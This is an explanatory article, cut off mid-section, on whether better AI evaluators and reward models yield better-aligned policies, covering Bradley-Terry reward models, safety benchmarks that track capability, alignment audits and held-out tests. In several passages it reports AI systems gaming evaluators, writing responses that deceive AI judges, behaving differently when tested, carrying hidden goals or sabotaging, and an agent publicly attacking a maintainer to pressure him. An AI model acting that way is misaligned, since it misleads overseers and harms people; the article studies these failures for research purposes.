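# Forecasting alignment progress when better evaluators do not yield better policies

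## Evaluators, policies and why one is expected to improve the other

Developers of large language models use evaluators to score their models' behaviour. An evaluator can be another AI model that grades each response, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or an audit. Developers also train models with some of these evaluators, by making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Progress in evaluation does not always bring progress in alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend), although this use in training is a reason to expect it to. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with two kinds of AI judge that had scored similarly on a fixed test. The scores that a stronger reference judge gave the model rose in one run and collapsed in the other.

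Forecasting alignment from evaluation results requires knowing how the evaluator affects the trained model. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it maps each prompt to a distribution over possible responses.

### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful and honest answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on such comparisons. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), developers usually first teach the model to imitate good responses. They then have people or other AI models compare responses to the same prompt, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train the original model, called the policy, to earn higher scores from the reward model.

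A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives each response one number. To connect numbers to comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of preferences from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it as the canonical choice. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

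$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

If response A has a score of 2 and response B has a score of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, while a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of log(1 + e^(score of the rejected response − score of the chosen one)). In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case fitting raises B's score and lowers A's.

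Only the gaps between these scores matter, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 8 means nothing by itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, still relies on a Bradley-Terry reward model, but it describes the scores as unbounded and noisy and notes that a higher score does not always go with a better response.

Many developers now skip the fitting step and have a language model grade responses directly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge checks a response against a list of weighted criteria and returns true or false for each. The reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria the response meets. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. Safety judges can be simpler. The one studied in *Jev-as-a-Reward*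 (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) returns a probability p that a response helps to cause harm, and the policy receives a reward of 1 − p.

### From a score to a changed policy

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This gives the user better-scoring answers without changing the policy.

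Policy gradient methods change the model itself. For one prompt, the training program samples several responses (eight is a common number), scores them and compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the policy to make the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, but does not directly push the middle two in either direction. The program then samples again from the slightly altered policy. The version that compares responses within a group is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and much of the recent research uses it.

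Both methods move the distribution of responses away from where it started, and the usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence, in units called nats. For a prompt with only two possible responses, imagine that training takes their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

The KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n sampling, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates it without any measurement, using the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 4 responses gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives only 5.9.

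In policy gradient training, developers often charge the policy for this movement. The quantity they maximise is then

$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy}),$$

where λ sets the price. At λ = 0.1, the shift from 50/50 to 90/10 costs 0.037, so it pays only if it raises the average reward by more than that. The penalty helps the model keep abilities that it acquired earlier. Not everyone includes it: Liu and colleagues set it to zero after finding that it did not improve their results.

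### Proxy reward, gold reward and accuracy

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, and the gold reward is the score that represents what the developer wants. Nobody can observe the gold reward directly in ordinary training, so researchers who want to study the difference between the two need a substitute for it. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels, which allowed them to track both scores during training.

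*SeekJudge* (2026) gives an example from agents that operate computer applications. An AI judge supplied the proxy reward, and a rule-based check of task completion served as the gold reward. Over 75 training steps with a judge called CUAJudge, the agent's pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points as scored by the judge and by 5.1 points as scored by the check. With SeekJudge as the judge, it rose by 13.7 and 9.5 points, respectively. Selecting a run by its proxy gain alone would therefore have favored the CUAJudge run, although its agent improved less on the check.

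Developers usually rate an evaluator by its ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which it prefers the response that is truly better. If the gold reward ranks three responses A, B, C in that order, and an evaluator scores them 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the evaluator orders A and B correctly, A and C correctly, and B and C incorrectly, for an accuracy of two thirds. In most of *RewardBench 2*, an evaluator must instead find the one correct response among four, so chance performance is 25%, compared with 50% on a test of pairs. An evaluator that scored A highest would pass this kind of test regardless of how it ordered B and C. Accuracy figures from benchmarks that measure it differently therefore can't be compared directly.

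An evaluator's accuracy on a benchmark also depends on whose responses the benchmark contains. An on-policy measurement uses responses written by the current policy, which are the only ones the evaluator scores during training. Most benchmarks are off-policy, meaning they contain responses from elsewhere, often from several other models. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy may mislead when these responses differ a lot from the policy's own.

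Behind all this stands Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An evaluator's score may track quality well across the responses that people happened to collect, and track it badly across the responses that a policy finds while searching for high scores. (Several distinct mechanisms can produce the effect.)

### The case for expecting better policies

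One decent argument for expecting better evaluators to yield better policies is that judging work is often easier than producing it. A reader can see that a summary misses the main point without being able to write a good one, and running tests on a program takes less skill than writing it. If the same holds for AI models, an evaluator can guide a policy towards work that the evaluator could not have done itself, and a model might even improve by grading its own responses.

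*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports such a case. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps on its own verdicts, improved from 7.22 to 13.64 on a test graded by a separate, fixed model. It reached 14.56 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 17.89 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. The method relies on rubrics, though, so part of the judging was presumably done in advance.

The strength of the argument depends on the kind of fault the evaluator has to notice. The top-ranked reward model in the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues scored 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions, a category that includes requests such as answering without the letter "u". A few lines of code can check that instruction perfectly. Harmful content can be harder to catch, because no such code exists for it. Lee and colleagues took ten responses that their safety judge had confidently passed but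 human annotators had labelled harmful, and gave them to other AI judges, including frontier models. No judge caught more than one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that, for creative writing, making a judge larger could keep helping even after it was larger than the policy. They decline to conclude that judging is intrinsically harder than generating, and their result doesn't imply that, but it does suggest that judging creative writing well takes substantial compute. The argument looks strongest where someone can state in advance what a correct response must contain.

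A more mechanical argument is that policy gradient training follows the evaluator's score, so a score closer to the gold reward should lead the policy closer to that reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) states that training on a proxy reward rests on this premise. If the proxy is good, raising its average should also raise the average gold reward.

Some experiments support the premise. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent that operates Android phones, trained with four sources of reward. With the most accurate source, at 94.6%, the agent's best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6%. The rate fell as accuracy fell, reaching 39.9% with a judge that was 88.8% accurate. The comparison covers only four sources, two of them equally accurate. The safety judge of Lee and colleagues was also useful, despite its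 blind spot. Combined with a reward for helpfulness, it cut the success rate of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.287 to at most 0.033 on HarmBench, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

Results like the HarmBench one show that training with an evaluator can beat training without one. But a forecaster usually needs to know whether a better evaluator beats one that was already good. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model with five different judges. All five raised its score, from 0.232 to between 0.506 and 0.643, but the most accurate judge produced the lowest score of the five.

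The argument that a better evaluator produces better outputs is nearly conclusive for best-of-n sampling. If an evaluator ranks every pair of responses as the gold reward does, the response it scores highest is also the best of the n by the gold reward. The scores themselves and the distances between them do not matter. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in this setting. The guarantee covers only the choice among the n responses the policy drew. It does not carry over to policy gradient training, where the distances between scores matter as well as their order.

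### Four links from evaluator to harm

When a developer announces that its new evaluator is several points more accurate than the last one, the public would like to know whether fewer people will be harmed. The evaluator's quality can affect the policy's score on independent tests, then the policy's behaviour in deployment, and then the harm that results, but a gain can be lost at each step. These stages are also measured in different units (accuracy, test scores, rates of bad behaviour, and injuries and losses), so there is no fixed rate for converting a gain in evaluator accuracy into a reduction in harm.

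Evaluator quality is measured against a reference, and the reference has errors. Xie and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found a weighted agreement of 90.9% when they checked 600 of its decisions by hand. In the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, the reference judge matched the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of story pairs. Past a certain point, an evaluator that agrees more closely with its reference may only be reproducing the reference's mistakes.

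An independent test needs a held-out evaluator, which the developer uses for neither training nor model selection. Gains often disappear on such a test because the policy has learned to exploit the evaluator that trained it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a first training recipe under which held-out scores peaked early and then collapsed for this reason; under the final recipe they rose throughout. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes an AI tutor whose developers corrected it against a metric of how well it adapted to the student. The metric rose at every decision point, but trained educators rated the corrected teaching lower in every category. The metric averaged separate scores for each activity, so a tutor could maximise it by repeating the single best-scoring activity. More accurate activity scores would not have helped. Independent tests can also share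 a weakness with the training evaluator. In the experiment of Liu and colleagues, the policy whose scores rose had learned to write responses that deceive AI judges, and it also did well on a public benchmark that uses an AI judge.

Deployed models receive prompts that no test contained, hold longer conversations, have access to tools, and face users who try to misuse them. Some models also detect when they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently outside tests.

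The harm a model does depends on its rate of bad behaviour, how much it is used, and which failures remain. If a developer halves the share of harmful responses but serves three times as many requests, the number of harmful responses rises by 50%. When Lee and colleagues trained policies on their judge's probabilities, harmful responses that the judge confidently passed became rarer in all eleven runs, but in most runs the harmful responses it could detect declined faster. In those runs, the responses it missed made up a larger share of the remaining harm, so a company that used the same judge to filter the deployed model's output would catch a smaller fraction of that harm.

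## Choosing a measure of alignment progress

A forecast of alignment progress has to be about a quantity that someone can look up later. Five such quantities are in common use. Some measure actual harm much more directly than others, but all five can improve while the models behave no better.

| Quantity | What it shows | Who uses it | How it can improve without better behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
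| Evaluator accuracy | How often a judge or reward model agrees with a reference | Researchers who build evaluators | The evaluator improves and the policy stays the same |
| Safety benchmark score | How a model responds to a fixed set of prompts | Developers announcing a model, customers comparing models | The model becomes more capable, or the developer changes the scorer |
| Audit findings | What misbehaviour an investigator can uncover | Developers before a release, government institutes | The model recognises the test, or the auditor misses more |
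| Misbehaviour rate in real use | How often the deployed model misbehaves, as far as monitoring can tell | Developers with access to usage data | Users bring easier requests, or the monitor misses more |
| Incidents | Failures that became known outside the laboratory | Regulators, journalists, the public | Fewer people report what happened |

Evaluator accuracy is the furthest from harm, and it can mislead even about the evaluator. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the test. A judge that answers "unsafe" every time therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall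 of 1, and its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690.$$

Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than a constant judge, which gives every record the same verdict, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant judge 0.5, the same as a coin flip, so it is the better measure for a forecast about this kind of evaluator.

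### Benchmarks that track capability

Safety benchmark scores are tempting because they are public and cover many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far such scores simply reflect general capability. (The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains.)

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares only how the two measures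 rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of two neighbours, it is 0.8.

In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
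| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore correlate with general capability about as strongly as those two mathematics sections correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were also strongly correlated with capability.

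The choice of formula can decide which half a benchmark falls into. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the score is

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p).$$

The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes very accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and whose confidence is 60% scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and whose confidence is 85% scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second score is much better, even though that model's confidence is ten points too low and the first model's is exactly right. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure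 based on the calibration error alone.

The next generation of models will probably be more capable, so a benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.8 will probably rise too. A forecaster could predict much of the rise from training compute (which correlated with TruthfulQA scores at 0.83) without knowing anything about the developer's alignment work. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra unit of capability comes with 3 extra points on a safety benchmark, and a new model gains 2 units of capability and 7 points. Its capability gain predicts 6 of those points, so at most 1 can be credited to better alignment methods, and that point could be noise.

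Whether to subtract the 6 points depends on what the forecast is for. If more capable models really repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the cause, and Ren and colleagues accept that a property tied to capability will probably keep improving. But in their data, more capable models were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. TruthfulQA scores can rise while both of those problems get worse, so they aren't enough to forecast alignment in general.

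Newer studies mostly agree, though their results are less clear-cut. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same concept. One such test is BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that developers report for recent commercial models. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

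On tests of refusal, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise a refusal score by making a model more cautious about everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same trade-off among 134 models. It also reports that three separate abilities were needed to explain results on eight safety benchmarks, and that the ability behind TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to strictness of refusal (a correlation of 0.01). A forecast that "safety scores" will rise is therefore too vague to check. A forecast about refusal should predict results on both a named test of harmful requests and a named test of harmless ones.

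A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark a good measure of alignment progress. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used data from Ren and colleagues to compare benchmarks that had passed their test. Many of them barely correlated with one another. The exceptions were three jailbreak tests, which correlated so strongly that a gain on all three is little more evidence of progress than a gain on one. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, has a different problem, because it counts a task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on a graduate-level science test. This is consistent with the worry that a model can appear safe because it is less capable, but doesn't prove it.

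These correlations can also change as more models are included. In an early comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge scores, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models it was +0.02. They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones did worse (−0.44). The relationship was much weaker among 40 models (−0.16), but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it really changed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. I would recalculate the correlation for the chosen benchmark on current models rather than rely on any single figure here.

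The scorer needs to stay the same, as well as the prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) crossed the prompts of five harm benchmarks with different scoring methods, and the choice of scorer affected the results more than the choice of prompts. If a developer replaces its AI judge between two releases, the change in score may come entirely from the new judge.

### Turning audits into a score

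In an alignment audit, a person or an AI agent investigates a model for bad behaviour and can follow up anything suspicious. Audits can find problems that no fixed test covers, but they produce lists of findings, which are hard to compare from year to year.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025), who works at Anthropic, proposed a standard score. Marks contrasts alignment research with the design of model architectures, where the goal is to make models predict text better for a given amount of training. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure. According to Marks, this makes it hard to bring in newcomers or tell which methods work, and leaves the field dependent on the opinions of a few leading figures.

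Under the proposal, researchers would build tools that help an AI auditing agent succeed on a standard set of test models with known faults. To test a tool, a researcher has the agent investigate one of these models many times with the tool and many times without it, then compares the success rates. Anthropic had already built such agents. In one game, the agent had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that many agents pooling their findings succeeded 42% of the time.

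Marks acknowledged that only one good test model existed for open-ended audits, and that building it had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. Marks also noted that tools might work on planted faults but fail on faults that arise naturally.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they mislead people. He argued that major scientific advances change which questions people ask, so nobody can design the right test in advance. If physicists after Galileo had organised their field around raising a number, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they could not have known which number mattered. Ngo wanted junior researchers to understand misalignment for themselves rather than optimise proxies that other people had designed.

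Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but replied that the proposal was for one particular metric and that critics should explain what is wrong with it. Marks also rejected the idea that measurement and understanding conflict, because solving a problem that nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

Ryan Greenblatt, who found the proposal reasonable, raised the kind of specific objection Marks had asked for. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply provoking them works well in tests. Greenblatt did not expect this to work on the most worrying future systems. If he is right, we would learn little about them from a rising score. This seems to me the strongest objection, and better test models could only partly address it.

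*AuditBench* (2026) partly follows this approach. It supplies 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours and an agent to investigate them. Tools that did well when researchers tested them alone often failed to help the agent, which supports Marks's case for measuring the whole audit. But the ranking of tools differed from the results Marks relied on. In those results, tools that examine the model's internals were among the most helpful, whereas the agent in AuditBench did best with tools that only send prompts and read responses. Researchers who relied on the first test model alone might have invested in the wrong tools.

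A more basic problem for a forecaster is that Marks's score measures how well auditors perform, so a rise from 13% to 42% does not mean that fewer models have hidden goals. The score can still help in interpreting audit results. Suppose a model has 20 problems and an audit catches 30% of them, so the developer reports 6. A year later the new model has 10 problems and a better audit catches 60%, so the developer again reports 6, although the number of problems has halved. The developer can detect this improvement from the two detection rates or, if those are unknown, by running the new audit on the old model and comparing the two models' counts.

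There is still little evidence about detection rates. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result covers only the easier case. Audit scores can also measure the wrong property. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions stripped of their safeguards, and small models with large ones. Scores for cooperating with misuse depended mainly on whether the safeguards had been removed, while scores for the realism of the scenario depended only on model size. Averaging all the scores would mix the effects of safeguards and size.

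### Real use and incidents

The rate of misbehaviour in real use is closest to what most people want to know, but it depends on the users and the surrounding software as well as the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), the same added software raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for letting evaluators watch both training and deployment, partly because a finished model may not show behaviour that was visible halfway through training.

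Incidents show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes an AI agent that published an attack on a volunteer open-source maintainer who had rejected its contribution, to force the volunteer to change their mind. One such case refutes the claim that models never do this, but incident counts are a poor measure of trends because they also rise with use, and few outsiders know how much use there was.

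### Training on an evaluator or holding it out

Training a model on a good new evaluator can improve the model, as training on Lee and colleagues' safety judge did. Afterwards, a high score from that evaluator may mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned the evaluator's mistakes. Training against a detector of bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

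Keeping the evaluator out of training keeps its score informative, but the score has no effect unless someone acts on it by delaying the release, repairing the training data or trying another method. Each such response makes the evaluator slightly less independent of the models it scores. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and the held-out test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer releases the highest-scoring version, its score will be about 3 points too high on average, even though none of the versions was trained on the test.

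Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company handles two separate risks to its alignment tests. The first is contamination, where the model has trained on the test itself. Anthropic says it used none of the data or specific scenarios from its alignment tests in training. The public datasets among its tests all contain canary strings, unique pieces of text that let a developer find and remove copies from the training data. The second risk is that training environments resemble the tests closely enough to make the results less predictive of the model's behaviour elsewhere, which the report connects with Goodhart's law. Anthropic's main defence is to generate many scenarios afresh for each run. It also did not build near-copies of the public tests for training.

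Anthropic trained on other artificial data about sycophancy, but on none about the most serious forms of sabotage it tests for, such as undermining research, so its sabotage results are cleaner evidence than its sycophancy results. Outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of all this. Clean tests can also still miss problems. An evaluation that was not about alignment found mildly concerning behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its alignment tests.

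Developers can also split the job between several evaluators. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents search for ways to correct a known fault, such as power-seeking or inventing facts. They see their results on one benchmark and try to improve them. A second benchmark, which they do not optimise for, tests for the same fault in different scenarios, a different subject or a different format. For power-seeking, it consists of text games that the agents have not used. Finally, an AI auditor invents new test situations. The second benchmark deliberately targets the same mechanism as the first, so a poor result means that the correction failed to generalise, but a good result is evidence only about that mechanism.

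A developer who knows that a held-out test is coming may prepare for it. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, written for NeurIPS 2026, models this as a game. Each task that matters to society has a weight. The evaluator and the developer each know some of the tasks, but not necessarily the same ones. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, the developer then chooses a model to maximise its expected score, and the evaluator runs the test. Society's benefit is the model's weighted average performance over all the tasks, including untested ones.

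Their first result is that a fixed, published test cannot guarantee the best outcome when it leaves out tasks that matter. The developer has no reason to spend effort on anything outside it. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random and keeps its collection private, the developer has to prepare for whatever it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi}),$$

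where B is the widest range of scores on any task, μ is the set of weights that society puts on the tasks, π̃ is the developer's guess about what the test will contain, and TV is the distance between the two. If the guess matches society's weights, the loss is zero.

For example, suppose a model has two equally important skills, say honesty and resistance to misuse, with scores a and b. The developer has a limited budget, so a² + b² can be at most 1. The evaluator can test only honesty.

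| What the developer expects | Honesty (the published score) | Resistance to misuse | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of honesty | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| A private test, either skill equally likely | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A private test, honesty 90% likely | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The published score is highest in the first row, where the outcome is worst. Anyone who forecast alignment from that score would rank the three cases in reverse order. The second row works only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

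The third row shows what happens as the developer learns. Each round of testing reveals some tasks, and the developer's guess moves closer to what the evaluator uses. Testing more tasks per round makes the score less noisy but reveals more tasks to the developer. In the model of Truong and colleagues, the upper limit on the loss after t rounds of k tasks, from a total of N, is proportional to kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks, this limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds of 8 tasks, or after about 13 rounds of 32. The evaluator can counteract this by looking for gaps in its set of tasks, for example through incident reports from users, and adding tasks to fill them.

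The theory depends on what developers believe, which is hard to observe, and the simulations use exam questions, with no data on alignment. Even if the individual questions are secret, a developer that knows an evaluator's blind spots has no reason to prepare for them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the test. New tasks arrive slowly too. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Their simulations did worst when every task was published and updates were rare, which they say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

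## Testing whether an evaluator's accuracy predicts the trained policy

Scoring a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, according to Malik and colleagues. Training a policy with that reward model takes far longer. If the benchmark score predicted how good the policy would be, forecasters would have a quick early sign of progress. The small comparisons described earlier gave conflicting results. Among four reward sources for phone agents, the more accurate ones produced better policies, but in Xie and colleagues' comparison of five judges, the most accurate judge produced the worst policy.

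### How the test works

Researchers take a set of evaluators of known accuracy and optimise copies of the same policy against each one, with the same prompts and settings. They then score every resulting policy on a separate outcome and calculate the correlation between accuracy and outcome. Most use the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight line accounts for, which is 76% for a correlation of 0.87 but only 14% for 0.37.

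Each point on the graph needs its own training run, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call prohibitively expensive in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Studying best-of-n sampling takes much less compute, because every evaluator can choose from the same stored responses. The evidence on best-of-n therefore covers over a hundred evaluators, while the evidence on training rarely covers more than ten.

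### A strong correlation for best-of-n and a plateau for training

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, a best-of-n experiment. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. The prompts came from seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected one response to each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average results of the responses they selected. Scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

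Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the responses. They had tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy with a lot of room for improvement, and I expect a lower figure for a policy that already answers most prompts well.

The same team also trained policies with 17 reward models, each starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests.

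| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three like these, but deliberately bad | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu models, trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

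In the first row, the benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Below about 50, a worse reward model did give a worse policy, so a developer can use the benchmark to rule out bad reward models but not to choose between good and very good ones.

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and also did best at best-of-16 selection. But the one that scored 72.6 raised the policy by only 0.4 points in PPO, while a reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to lineage, because the policy was a Tulu model and these three reward models were built from a Llama one. Both of those models descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with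 a weaker KL penalty. However, the evidence comes from only three reward models from one family and one policy, and the team did not test the reverse pairing, a Llama policy with Tulu reward models.

Four earlier sets of benchmark scores also did not predict the poor results of the Llama-based reward models. Across the same 17 reward models, these scores correlated with RewardBench 2 at between 0.89 and 0.97. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

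The plateau probably looks flatter than it is because the team reported the best intermediate version of the policy for each reward model, across several settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would be recorded at its peak.

### Evaluators with equal accuracy and different policies

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked two policies throughout training and saw such a collapse. They compared two AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. The judges' scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

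| Benchmark | Accuracy of RRM-32B | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 |

(Lai and colleagues split each four-response question of RewardBench 2 into three pairs, so these scores are much higher than those of Malik and colleagues and not comparable with them.)

They then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

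Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the judges' reasons. In their example, a user froze during a presentation, and a judge correctly picks the kinder of two replies but gives its bullet points as the reason. They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, it was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained by a judge that rewards bullet points can earn reward by adding them, and the judge's accuracy on existing pairs doesn't reveal this.

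An earlier experiment found the same kind of scatter under more controlled conditions. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They let each of the ten play the gold reward in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

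$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward from training on the proxy}}{\text{gain in gold reward from training on the gold reward itself}}.$$

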